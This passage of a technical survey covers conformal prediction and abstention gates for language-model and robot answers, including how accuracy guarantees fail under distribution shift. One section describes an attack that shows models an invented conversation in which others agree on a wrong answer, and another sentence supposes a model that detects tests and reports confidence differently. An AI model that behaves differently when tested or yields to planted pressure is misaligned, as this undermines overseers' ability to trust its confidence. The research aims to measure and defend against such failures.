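If the 1,000 cases had only two possible answers and no set were empty, all 100 errors would be among the 500 released answers, for an error rate of 20%. An operator can estimate this error rate without labels by counting the two kinds of set. The formula is exact when the predictor learns each true label before the next case. With one fixed calibration set, coverage will differ somewhat from $1-\alpha$, and Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues show that earlier papers overlooked this. Some answer rates are also unattainable. On a dataset of about a thousand chemicals, at most 40% of the sets had one candidate, whatever $\alpha$ was.

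The gap can be much larger when sets containing only a particular label are rare. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite an analysis of drug-discovery data in which the sets were supposed to leave out the true label only 1% of the time. More than 30% of the compounds whose set contained only "active" were not active. These figures are compatible if such sets are rare. If they made up 2% of all cases, for example, a 30% error rate among them would add only 0.6 percentage points to the overall error rate.

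### What the variants limit

Several variants of conformal prediction limit quantities that are closer to what a gate needs. All of these limits hold on average, and the last column gives the corresponding rate in the example:

| Method | Quantity it limits | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | Sets without the truth, as a share of all cases | 10% |
| Conformal abstention, by risk control | Wrong released answers, as a share of all cases | 8% |
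| Conformal selection | Wrong answers, as a share of those accepted in a batch | 16% |
| Selection-conditional coverage | Sets without the truth, as a share of selected cases | 16% |

Conformal risk control replaces "the set leaves out the truth" with any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. It chooses the most permissive threshold at which

$$\frac{\text{sum of calibration losses}+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

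The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. Under exchangeability, the expected loss on that case is then at most $\alpha$.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applies this to language models. The loss is 1 if the model answers and is wrong, and 0 if it is right or abstains. A stricter threshold can turn answers into abstentions but never the reverse, so it cannot raise the loss, and the condition is met. But the average loss is the error rate among answered questions multiplied by the share of questions answered. With a 5% limit on average loss, a model that answers one question in ten could be wrong on half of its answers.

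The guarantee requires few labels. Nineteen calibration questions with no released error are enough for a 5% limit, whereas a Clopper-Pearson certificate for one threshold needs 45 released answers without an error. The guarantee needs fewer because it averages over calibration sets as well as questions, so the error rate can be well above 5% with an unlucky calibration set. By itself, an average of 5% only ensures that the true rate reaches 50% for at most one calibration set in ten. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore also test stricter bounds that hold for a given calibration set with high probability.

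The experiments used Gemini Pro, an early Google model. For each question, the model generated a main answer and ten extra samples, and the score was the number of samples that the same model classified as matching the main answer. The method kept errors within the limit on both datasets. It abstained less than a gate based on token probabilities on the dataset with long answers, and the two did about equally well on TriviaQA.

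Those long answers were hard to grade. When Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 answers by hand, they found that one standard word-overlap measure had misgraded 45 of them and a second had misgraded 13. They instead had the model rate each answer's similarity to the reference, and chose a cut-off that produced 4 grading errors in a hand-checked sample of 100. They calculated that the measured error rate could still be up to 5 percentage points too low, which is the entire error rate that many limits allow.

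Conformal risk control does not guarantee a limit on the accepted error rate, because that rate can rise when a stricter threshold withholds a right answer but still releases a wrong one. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that the guarantee can then fail by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a repair that assigns each case the worst loss it would have at the current threshold or any stricter one. This repair is useless for the accepted error rate. Written as a loss, the rate assigns $\alpha$ to each abstention, and every case becomes an abstention at some stricter threshold. Each case therefore has a loss of at least $\alpha$ after the repair, so no threshold passes and the gate withholds every answer.

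Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gets further by asking how much the chosen threshold depends on any single calibration example. If removing one example barely moves it, the expected loss exceeds the limit by at most a small slack $\beta$. For a gate, this gives

$$\text{accepted error rate}\ \le\ \alpha+\frac{\beta}{\text{answer rate}}.$$

The paper's corollary omits the division by the answer rate, which makes the bound too optimistic for a gate that seldom answers. In a test on ImageNet photographs with 1,000 calibration examples and a 10% limit, the estimated slack was 0.006, and the uncorrected method slightly exceeded the limit. At an answer rate of 50%, that slack would allow an excess of 1.2 percentage points over the limit. The slack is small when the score ranks answers well, so this guarantee, unlike a Clopper-Pearson certificate, depends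 partly on the score's quality. Angelopoulos estimates the slack by resampling the calibration data, but nobody has yet proved that the estimate is reliable.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the useful figure is how often the model is right when it answers, because an operator can already see whether it answered. The method uses a quantile of the uncertainty scores to set the answer rate, then computes a lower bound on the accuracy of the released answers. The score combines the model's confidence with measurements of how strongly the layers thought to store facts shift its internal state. Across six datasets, 75% of the released answers were right on average.

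The accuracy bound is weaker than it looks because its formula treats the model's accuracy on the calibration set as its true accuracy. A model with a true accuracy of 80% will answer all ten questions in a ten-question calibration set correctly about 11% of the time. In those cases, with a target answer rate of 90%, the formula would guarantee that at least 92% of released answers are right, even if the score is random and only 80% are. The discrepancy would be small with thousands of calibration questions, but a finite-sample guarantee has to account for it.

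### Accepting answers in batches

Conformal selection, a method by Jin and Candès, works on a batch of $m$ new answers. It compares each one with the $n_0$ calibration answers that were wrong:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of wrong calibration answers that score at least as high}}{n_0+1}.$$

A small $p$ means few known errors scored as well as this answer. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest $p$ is at most $\alpha k/m$, and accepts the $k$ answers with the smallest $p$. This limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong answers among those accepted.

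Balaji shows why the method often accepts nothing. The values of $p$ lie on a lattice, since each is a multiple of $1/(n_0+1)$, and none can be smaller than $1/(n_0+1)$. Accepting $k$ answers therefore requires

$$\frac{1}{n_0+1}\le\frac{\alpha k}{m}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad k\ \ge\ \frac{m}{\alpha(n_0+1)}.$$

With 25 calibration errors, a 10% limit and a batch of 100, the procedure must accept either at least 39 answers or none. It can accept 39 answers that outscore all 25 errors, but if only 30 do and the rest score poorly, it accepts nothing, even though those 30 may be excellent.

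Labelling more right answers doesn't help, because only errors count towards $n_0$. A more accurate model makes fewer errors and also needs a stricter limit, so it is harder to certify with this procedure. In Balaji's tests on mathematics problems, six of the seven models had only 6 to 24 errors in the calibration set. With the limit set at the base error rate, the procedure accepted nothing in 74% of runs on average. For Qwen3-8B, one of the most accurate models, the minimum was larger than the whole batch. The seventh and weakest model had 108 errors, which brought the minimum down to 2% of the batch, and the procedure accepted some of its answers in at least 79% of runs, whichever score was used.

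As with rarely issued certificates, a batch in which the procedure accepts nothing counts as a success, with an error share of zero. If the procedure accepts something in only a quarter of batches, a 10% limit on the average error share across all batches allows an average of 40% in that quarter.

Jin and Ren instead want the set to contain the truth with probability $1-\alpha$ given that the case was selected, for example because its first set held a single candidate. Selection breaks exchangeability because the selected case is no longer typical of the calibration data. Their method restores exchangeability by keeping only the calibration examples that would also have been selected in the new case's place, and then builds a new set from those examples.

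The new set may have more than one candidate. In the example, 16% of the 500 single-candidate sets were wrong, so reaching 90% coverage among those cases requires adding candidates to some of the sets. If a gate then released only the sets that still had one candidate, it would be selecting again, and the guarantee would not apply to those answers.

### A guarantee for each input

Set coverage is an average over inputs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, as long as they are right for enough of the older patients. Each patient would prefer a 95% chance given their own age, history and symptoms.

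No useful method can guarantee this for every possible distribution of data, for much the same reason that no dataset can verify calibration for each case. If inputs vary continuously, a new patient's exact combination of features almost certainly never appeared in the data, so a method with this guarantee has to allow for any outcome for that patient. Vovk, and separately Lei and Wasserman, proved that the method's ranges must have infinite expected length at almost every such input.

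The same reasoning applies to multiple-choice questions that never repeat exactly. A gate that guaranteed 90% coverage for every question would have to include each of five options in its prediction set at least 90% of the time, whether or not that option was right. It would therefore leave out at most half an option per question on average. The gate answers only when the set contains a single option, which means leaving out four, so it could answer at most one question in eight.

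Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be easier to achieve, such as 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. Ranges that cover at least 99.5% of all patients achieve this trivially, because even if all the patients they miss belong to one such group, those patients make up at most 5% of it. But such ranges can be very wide. The paper's main theorem shows that no method can do essentially better, because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of patients who have nothing in common.

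Useful guarantees are possible for groups named in advance. If the groups don't overlap, such as men under 25 and men from 25 to 35, the operator calibrates each group on its own examples. If they do, Barber and colleagues give each patient the widest range required by any group the patient belongs to. This works when the collection of groups is simple relative to the amount of data. If a group is everyone within some distance of a given patient, the complexity grows with the number of features. With 1,000 examples and 4,000 continuous measurements per patient, covering every such neighbourhood is again no improvement on the trivial solution. Other researchers change the target, and *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists coverage for each possible true label as one alternative.

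### Robots that ask for help

The best-known gate of this kind is KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) presented in *Robots That Ask For Help* for robots that take instructions in everyday language. If told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, the robot should ask which bowl the person means. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The options are labelled A to E, and split conformal prediction selects which ones to keep based on the model's probability for each letter. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it shows the remaining options to a person, who picks the right one or stops the robot.

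Set coverage is a sensible target here because the task succeeds whenever the set contains the right step, which either the robot takes or the person chooses. Set coverage therefore equals the success rate of the robot and the person together, but it doesn't limit how often the robot is wrong when it acts alone. With the numbers from the 1,000 cases, 90% of tasks would succeed, while 16% of the robot's unassisted actions would be mistakes.

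Ren and colleagues want the guarantee to hold for the calibration set they have. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) shows that split conformal prediction provides this without modification, at a slightly lower coverage. By a rough calculation from their formula, an operator with 400 examples who wants 85% success with 99% confidence has to calibrate for about 89%. Labelling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

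The steps of a multi-step task are not exchangeable, because each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one example and score it by the lowest probability that the model gives to the correct option at any step. That minimum is above the cut-off exactly when the correct option's probability is above it at every step, so the robot can apply the same cut-off one step at a time and the guarantee covers the whole task.

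In simulated tests with blocks and bowls, KnowNo came closest overall to its 85% target across three kinds of ambiguous instruction. Asking the model to say whether it was certain gave no control over the success rate. The tests on real robots compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds up the model's uncalibrated probabilities until they reach a chosen total:

| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
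|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 92% of trials |
| Sorting toy food, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% of trials |
| Sorting toy food, no help | 41% | 38% | never |
| Office kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Office kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Office kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | never |

The plans met their targets, but the robot completed only 76% of tasks in the kitchen. The guarantee doesn't cover dropped objects or failed grasps, and it assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly and that the person never chooses wrongly. In the kitchen, the robot acted alone in 33% of trials, and the plan was wrong in 13% of trials. If all the wrong plans occurred when it acted alone, 39% of its unassisted plans were wrong, and the guarantee still held.

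When Ren and colleagues substituted GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the plans still met the 85% target, but the system asked for help 86% of the time. As with the certificates, a poor score made the gate answer less often, but the guarantee still held.

Ren and colleagues suggested increasing the number of single-candidate sets so that the robot would interrupt people less. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) develops a method that balances single-candidate sets against average set size while keeping the coverage guarantee. At 90% coverage, raising the share of single-candidate sets from 50% to 70% also lowers the upper bound on the error rate among answers accepted without help, from 20% to about 14%. Coverage alone would lower that bound to 10% only if every set had a single candidate, in which case the gate would never abstain.

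## What happens when deployment differs from the calibration data

A certificate describes the population that supplied the calibration set. If the gate is then used on different cases, the certificate may still be true of the old population, but people are now relying on answers for the new one. An operator who knows exactly what changed can sometimes correct for it. In experiments without this correction, the error rate among accepted answers on harder tasks was often close to the model's error rate with no gate.

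### Where the proofs use exchangeability

Balaji's proof for the Clopper-Pearson certificate treats the calibration answers above a threshold $t$ as independent draws, each wrong with the same probability $R(t)$. The proof covers only $R(t)$, the error rate above $t$ in the calibration population. To apply the certificate in deployment, the operator has to assume that $R(t)$ is the same there. Fixed-sequence testing needs the same assumption because it uses the same count.

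The argument behind conformal prediction ranks the new case's score together with the $n$ calibration scores. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, separate this argument into two parts. The first part is arithmetic, and establishes that the set contains the true answer exactly when that answer's score is among the $k$ lowest of all $n+1$ scores. The second part gives the probability of that event, and only this part depends on exchangeability. If true answers tend to get higher (worse) scores in deployment, the new score might be among the lowest 90 of 100 only 70% of the time.

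Exchangeability can fail even when the workload hasn't changed. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, predicted how long simulated aircraft engines would last, using many measurements from each engine. When they split the measurements at random, the same engine could supply both training and calibration data, so the calibration errors were too small. Coverage on new engines was 2 to 6 percentage points lower than when they calibrated on whole engines the model had not seen, and up to 12 points lower in the worst-covered range of remaining life. A language model's calibration set would have the same fault if it contained questions about documents already used to train the confidence score.

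### The same gate on a harder workload

Suppose the gate from the example of 10,000 cases moves to a workload on which the model would get 3,000 cases wrong instead of 1,000. Suppose also that the gate treats right and wrong answers exactly as before, so it still releases 30% of the wrong ones and about 86% of the right ones:

| | Model would be right | Model would be wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
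| Gate releases the answer | 5,989 | 900 | 6,889 |
| Gate withholds the answer | 1,011 | 2,100 | 3,111 |
| Total | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |

The accepted error rate rises from 3.75% to 900/6,889, or about 13%. The miss rate is still 30%, and the gate is as good as ever at telling right answers from wrong ones. It just has more wrong answers to deal with. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{\text{accepted error rate}}{1-\text{accepted error rate}}=\frac{\text{base error rate}}{1-\text{base error rate}}\times\frac{\text{miss rate}}{\text{share of right answers released}}.$$

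The last fraction is 0.30/0.856, or about 0.35, so the gate cuts the odds of an error to about a third of what they would be without it, whatever the workload. If the operator had certified a limit of 4%, the error rate with the gate would exceed it once the base error rate passed about 10.6%, barely above the original 10%.

This example is optimistic, because on a new workload the score may also become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

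### How much coverage a shift can cost

The loss can't exceed a limit that depends on how far the new cases are from the old ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, measure the difference by total variation distance, written $d_{TV}$. This is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let $S$ be the list of the $n$ calibration scores followed by the new case's score, and let $S^{(i)}$ be the same list after the new case and calibration case $i$ have traded places. For ordinary split conformal prediction,

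$$\text{lost coverage}\ \le\ \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{TV}\bigl(S,\,S^{(i)}\bigr).$$

If the cases are exchangeable, swapping a calibration case with the new case doesn't change the joint distribution, so the bound is zero. If the cases are independent, each term in the bound is at most twice the distance between the distributions of calibration case $i$ and the new case.

When all the calibration cases come from one distribution and the new case comes from another at distance $d$, a simpler argument shows that coverage falls by at most $d$. Once the calibration data have fixed the cut-off, "the set contains the truth" is a single event whose probability can differ by at most $d$ between the two distributions. The same argument works for the event that the gate releases a wrong answer. In the harder workload, the share of would-be errors rose from 10% to 30% and nothing else changed,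 so $d$ is 0.2. Released errors were 3% of all cases before, so they can be at most 23% now. With 69% of cases now answered, the error rate among accepted answers can be at most 33%; the actual rate is 13%.

The bound holds but is loose, and an operator usually can't calculate it because the distance depends on the correct answers in deployment. Barber and colleagues say that the result is meaningless when the distance is large, and that users need some prior idea of how the data might change. The bound also doesn't give the direction of the error. Coverage falls below the target if outcomes become harder to predict and rises above it if they become easier.

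Coverage stays the same if the new cases differ only in features that don't affect the scores, because the bound compares scores rather than raw inputs. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is often much smaller than total variation. In one of the paper's examples, the new bound could establish 90% coverage, at least for large samples, while the older bound could not do so at any setting.

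Barber and colleagues also let the operator give some calibration cases less weight, as long as the weights are fixed in advance. If the data drift over time, for instance, older cases can get less weight. On records of Australian electricity use, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. But discounting old cases leaves fewer to calibrate on, so the prediction sets tend to get larger. If an operator gave every old case a weight of zero, coverage would not drop, but each set would contain every possible answer.

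### Correcting for a known shift

Tibshirani and colleagues restore the full guarantee for one kind of change, which statisticians call covariate shift. The mix of inputs changes, but the relation between an input and its correct answer does not. Let $w(x)$ be how many times more likely input $x$ is in deployment than in calibration. The method gives calibration case $i$ the weight

$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(x_j)+w(x)},$$

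where $x$ is the new input. The new input gets the remaining weight, which the method places at an infinitely bad score. The cut-off $\hat q$ is then the score below which a share $1-\alpha$ of the total weight lies. If the new input's own weight is more than $\alpha$, the cut-off is infinite and the set contains everything. For a gate this amounts to abstaining because the calibration data contain too few similar cases, however confident the model is.

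In a test on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, the method's average coverage was 90.2% without a shift, against a target of 90%. It fell to 82.2% when the test cases were resampled to favour certain conditions. Weighting the calibration data by the exact ratios of test to calibration likelihood brought it back to 90.8%.

Coverage varied more from one trial to the next after weighting, because a few calibration cases carried much of the weight. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

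$$\hat n=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration questions are routine and 100 are unusual, but deployment brings equal numbers of each. Each routine question gets a weight of about 0.56 and each unusual one a weight of 5, so the effective sample size is 360. If only 10 of the 1,000 had been unusual, the effective sample size would be about 40.

The correction requires the right ratios, which engineers can estimate from unlabelled inputs if the old and new inputs overlap. Wrong ratios can do harm; for example, Barber and colleagues point out that the weighted method loses its guarantee if an operator applies it to data that hasn't shifted.

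Researchers have also studied weighting for label shift, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. In label shift, the mix of labels changes but the inputs that go with each label don't. The harder workload is an example if the label is "right" or "wrong". The odds formula would then give the new accepted error rate from the new base error rate, but the operator doesn't know the new base error rate.

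### Prediction intervals outside the training range

Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. Each method had to give an interval for a numerical quantity, such as the strength of concrete, that would contain the true value 95% of the time. They compared test cases from the same population as the training data, a soft shift that changed the mix of cases, and a hard shift to conditions with little or no precedent in the training data. Results for three of the conformal methods were:

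| Method | Coverage, no shift | Coverage, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Cases answered, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | 96% | 89% | 48% | 100% |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 56% | 100% |
| The same, weighted by input | 96% | 95% | 88% | 15% |

Quantile regression lets the interval's width vary from case to case. The weighted method's 88% includes only the cases it answered, on the four datasets where it answered any. The 11 methods that always gave an interval had average coverage between 40% and 75% under the hard shift.

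In one dataset, for example, models learned the heating needs of simulated buildings with glazing of up to 25%, then had to predict them at 40%. Models built from decision trees can't continue a trend past their last split, so they repeated the values they had learned at 25%. Their intervals contained the true value only 2% to 4% of the time. Conformal calibration didn't help because it widened the intervals by an amount calculated from data where the predictions were good.

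The weighted method mostly avoided such failures by abstaining. On the five datasets where the new conditions lay outside the training range, it declined 98% of cases, which is sensible when the calibration data don't cover them. But it answered about 3% of the cases involving older concrete, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true strength. Under the soft shift, it abstained no less often when given the exact weights, so the abstentions were caused by the small effective sample rather than errors in estimating the weights.

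Weighting can't correct for a change in the relation between inputs and answers. In one example, a model that converted an air-quality sensor's readings into carbon monoxide levels was trained on data recorded before December. Winter conditions and the ageing of the sensor then changed what a given reading meant, but nearly all the readings stayed within their old range, so weights based on the inputs couldn't reflect the change. The weighted method still covered 95% of the cases it answered, but its theorem didn't guarantee that coverage. The same problem arises for a language model when a new law changes the correct answer to a question but not the question's wording.

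### Confidence scores on new tasks

Researchers knew about this weakness well before current language models. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, distorted photographs in 16 ways, at five intensities each, and measured the calibration of image classifiers. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images, but its calibration error grew significantly as the distortion increased. Groups of separately trained networks stayed better calibrated, and five networks gave most of the benefit. In a digit-recognition test, most methods gave confident wrong answers when shown images of a completely different kind.

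*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) tried to make the gate work on unfamiliar questions. It trained a separate classifier to predict whether a question-answering model would be right, based on the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. It trained the classifier on a mix of the original kind of question and a second, known kind, so that it might also work on a third kind it had not seen.

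Balaji's test is closer to the certificates in use now. He used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, to train confidence scores and certify thresholds, then applied both unchanged to science questions, common-sense questions and logic puzzles. The error limit was each model's base error rate on GSM8K. He tested 72 combinations of model, benchmark and score. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the limit in 40 of the 45 combinations where the new task's base error rate was above the limit, and in none of the 27 where it was below.

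That split looks more informative than it is. A gate that released answers at random would be expected to exceed the limit in all 45 of the harder combinations and none of the easier ones. The more telling result is that the accepted error rate was typically 94% of the new base error rate, so the gates were removing hardly any errors. The results for the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, Balaji's best-performing combination on GSM8K, are typical of the problem:

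| Benchmark | Base error rate | Accepted error rate | Average answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, used for calibration | 16% | 9% | 72% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 7% | 6% | 60% |
| Three logic tasks | 19% | 17% | 60% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 15% | 52% |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 33% | 29% | 59% |

On GSM8K, the gate cut the odds of an error roughly in half, but on the other tasks it divided them by only about 1.1 to 1.4, calculated from rounded figures. The 13% in the earlier example assumed that the gate releases right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, and that assumption was therefore false here. A gate can also raise the error rate, as it did when Qwen2.5-7B got 41% of the logic tasks wrong but 45% of the answers released by gating on one score were wrong.

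The failure wasn't universal. For Qwen3.5-4B, a score based on token probabilities reduced errors from 7% to 2% on the science questions and from 20% to 10% on CommonsenseQA, although the model answered on average only 11% of the science questions and 5% of the CommonsenseQA questions. All the models were small, and the scores were trained only on mathematics. A score trained on many subjects might transfer better.

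Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, studied models that choose from a list of options, as software might do to route a customer's message. They trained a score to predict errors on four ordinary tasks and two others that stood in for future shifts. The score combined the highest probability, its margin over the second highest, the spread of the probabilities and the number of options. They then certified a threshold for a 10% error limit and tested it in nine shifted settings, using three separately fine-tuned copies of each model, for 27 tests per model. Some settings had new subjects, and others changed the mix of answers or the list of options.

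| Gate | Model | Tests over the limit | Answer rate | Average accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score | Qwen3-0.6B | 5 of 27 | 37.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest probability | Qwen3-0.6B | 15 of 27 | 43.4% | 16.0% |
| One-candidate conformal sets | Qwen3-0.6B | 14 of 27 | 53.6% | 24.5% |
| Learned score | Qwen3-4B | 3 of 27 | 55.8% | 4.8% |
| Highest probability | Qwen3-4B | 5 of 27 | 55.5% | 7.7% |
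| One-candidate conformal sets | Qwen3-4B | 9 of 27 | 73.8% | 12.1% |

The first two gates used the same certification method on the same data, so the difference in their results came from the score. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a single threshold on the highest probability doesn't transfer between tasks with four options and tasks with 77. The conformal gate did badly partly because it had no guarantee limiting the error rate among accepted answers. The 27 tests reuse the same questions, so the counts are only a rough guide to how often each gate would fail elsewhere.

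Even the learned score failed badly on some kinds of input. When Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from the list, so that every answer was wrong, the gate still released 64% of the smaller model's answers and 83% of the larger one's. On two sets of messages with many possible categories, 30% to 60% of the smaller model's answers were wrong even among the 5% it was most confident about, so even a very strict threshold would not have met the limit. A more elaborate version of the system, which recognised unfamiliar inputs and applied a stricter threshold to them, made little difference.

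A shift can also hide inside a steady average, as when Ortiz removed video frames and errors rose only on descriptive questions.

### Better calibration without a guarantee

Fine-tuning and temperature scaling greatly improved calibration in the same study. The smaller model's expected calibration error, averaged over the shifted settings, fell from 28.9% to 8.7%. But the gate on that fine-tuned model's highest probability still exceeded the 10% limit in more than half of the tests.

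These results are compatible because calibration error is an average over all answers, while the limit applies only to released ones. If a gate releases 43% of answers and the overall calibration error is 8.7%, the error rate among released answers could be about 20 percentage points higher than the scores imply, in the worst case where all the overconfidence is in answers above the threshold.

A certificate can fail in deployment even if the model's confidence scores remain perfectly calibrated, because the error rate among released answers also depends on the mix of scores above the threshold. Suppose an operator certifies a threshold of 0.7. In the calibration data, 90% of released answers score 0.98 and the rest score 0.75, so with perfect calibration the error rate is 4.3%. If the two scores are equally common in deployment, the error rate rises to 13.5%, even though each score still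 equals the probability that the answer is correct.

A threshold of 0.9 would keep errors under 10% whatever the mix of cases, provided the scores stayed calibrated. But a low calibration error on last month's shift is no evidence that the scores will stay calibrated on the next one. Saeed and colleagues accept that no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts and report only how often errors exceeded the limit in their tests. Recertifying the gate would cover a new population, but this requires labelled cases from that population, which are available only after it has arrived.

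### Choosing answers by their score

Selecting among several answers can break the guarantee even when the questions come from the same population as the calibration questions. Many systems use best-of-$n$, which samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If the operator calibrated the gate on single answers, the selected answers aren't exchangeable with them, because they were chosen for scoring highest on the same score that the gate checks.

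Suppose the model in the 10,000-case example always gets the same 1,000 questions wrong, and each wrong answer it samples has an independent 30% chance of passing the gate. With one sample per question, the gate releases 300 errors. With eight, the chance that at least one wrong answer passes is

$$1-0.7^8\approx 0.94,$$

so the gate releases about 942 errors. It also releases virtually all 9,000 right answers. The accepted error rate is then 9.5%, almost the same as with no gate. More sampling has given each mistake more chances to get a high score.

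Real sampling can also help, because a model that is wrong once may be right on another attempt. Balaji measured the net effect on two models with up to 32 solutions per math problem. These are the accepted error rates as multiples of the limit:

| Model and score | One solution | Best of 8 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 0.87 | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-4B, token probabilities | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.12 |
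| Qwen3.5-4B, token probabilities | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

In the worst case, a gate with a limit of about 10% had an error rate of about 15% on accepted answers. These figures count only the random splits in which the procedure issued a certificate. For that gate, it did so in only 4.5% of 1,000 splits of the same problems, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. The measured error rate exceeded the limit in at most 5.6% of all splits, because most splits produced no certificate.

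Selection didn't reliably improve the answers, either. On Qwen3-4B, accuracy when choosing by the probe's score was highest with two solutions per problem and about three percentage points lower with 32. On Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy with the probe kept improving as the number of solutions grew, which explains why that gate stayed within its limit.

The operator can restore the guarantee with Jin and Ren's approach to selection, which here means applying best-of-$n$ to the calibration problems too and certifying the threshold on the selected answers. But the wrong answers that remain after selection have high scores, so the procedure rarely finds a threshold it can certify. For three of the four gates, the average answer rate fell from between 2% and 5% with one solution to 0.5% or less with 32. For the fourth, the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, it rose from 9% to 22%, because selection had reduced the model's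 own error rate to below the limit.

### When other models influence the answer

A model's confidence can change even when the question stays the same. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then showed the models the same questions with an invented conversation in which several other participants all gave the same wrong answer. Set coverage fell from 90% to 74%.

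The loss has a simple exact form. If $F_0$ and $F_1$ are the cumulative distributions of the correct answer's score before and after the change, then

$$\text{lost coverage}=F_0(\hat q)-F_1(\hat q).$$

Coverage changes only when the correct answer's score crosses the cut-off. In one run, the false consensus pushed the correct answer out of the set for 19.8% of questions and brought it in for 3.2%, so coverage fell by 16.6 percentage points. When the other participants disagreed with each other, or all gave the right answer, coverage rose to about 94%.

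Weighting by the question does not help here, because each question is as likely as before, so every weight is 1. An engineer could count the conversation as part of the input, but would then need to know how often each conversation occurs in deployment, and an attacker who writes the conversations can change those frequencies at will. A similar problem could arise without an attacker if a model detected tests and expressed its confidence differently in them than in normal use.

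Average coverage can also hide a targeted attack. In an attack that didn't require knowing the correct answers, Hu and Su applied the false consensus only to the 10% of questions the models were least confident about. Overall coverage fell from 90% to 86%, but coverage on the attacked questions fell from 92% to 52%.

A gate that acts only on one-candidate sets can act on a wrong answer if pressure leaves that answer as the only candidate. Hu and Su looked at questions where the false consensus had changed the preferred answer from right to wrong. When they averaged the four models' probabilities, the gate acted on the wrong answer in 12% of these cases. With Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model they tested and the most confident before any pressure, it did so in 71%.

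Calibrating on answers given under the same pressure restored 90% coverage, but the system then acted alone on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% without pressure. Recalibration accounts for little of that drop, since the original gate already acted alone on only 9.2% of questions under pressure. The remedy also requires the operator to know in advance what kind of pressure to calibrate for, and an operator who could identify the affected questions could remove the false messages instead.

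## What unlabelled data, labelled audits and scope checks add

When a workload changes, the model's confidence may not change with it, so an operator who watches only the confidence score can miss the change. The operator can also examine unlabelled inputs from deployment, have users and experts judge some of the answers, and use software to check the conditions around an input, such as the language of a document or the weather in front of a camera.

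### Rival rules that fit the same data

Unlabelled inputs are the easiest of these to obtain. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves that such inputs can support a guarantee however much the inputs have changed since training. In its framework, PQ learning, $P$ is the distribution of the training inputs and $Q$ is the distribution in deployment. The learner receives $n$ labelled examples from $P$ and $n$ unlabelled ones from $Q$. It returns a rule $h$ for answering yes-or-no questions and a set of inputs on which to use it. The correct answers must follow an unknown rule $f$ from a known class $C$, such as all linear rules.

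Their algorithm, Rejectron, doesn't use a confidence score:

1. Choose a rule $h$ in $C$ that fits every training example.
2. Find a rival rule in $C$ that agrees with $h$ on all the training inputs but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining deployment inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the deployment inputs, reject every input on which they disagree and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

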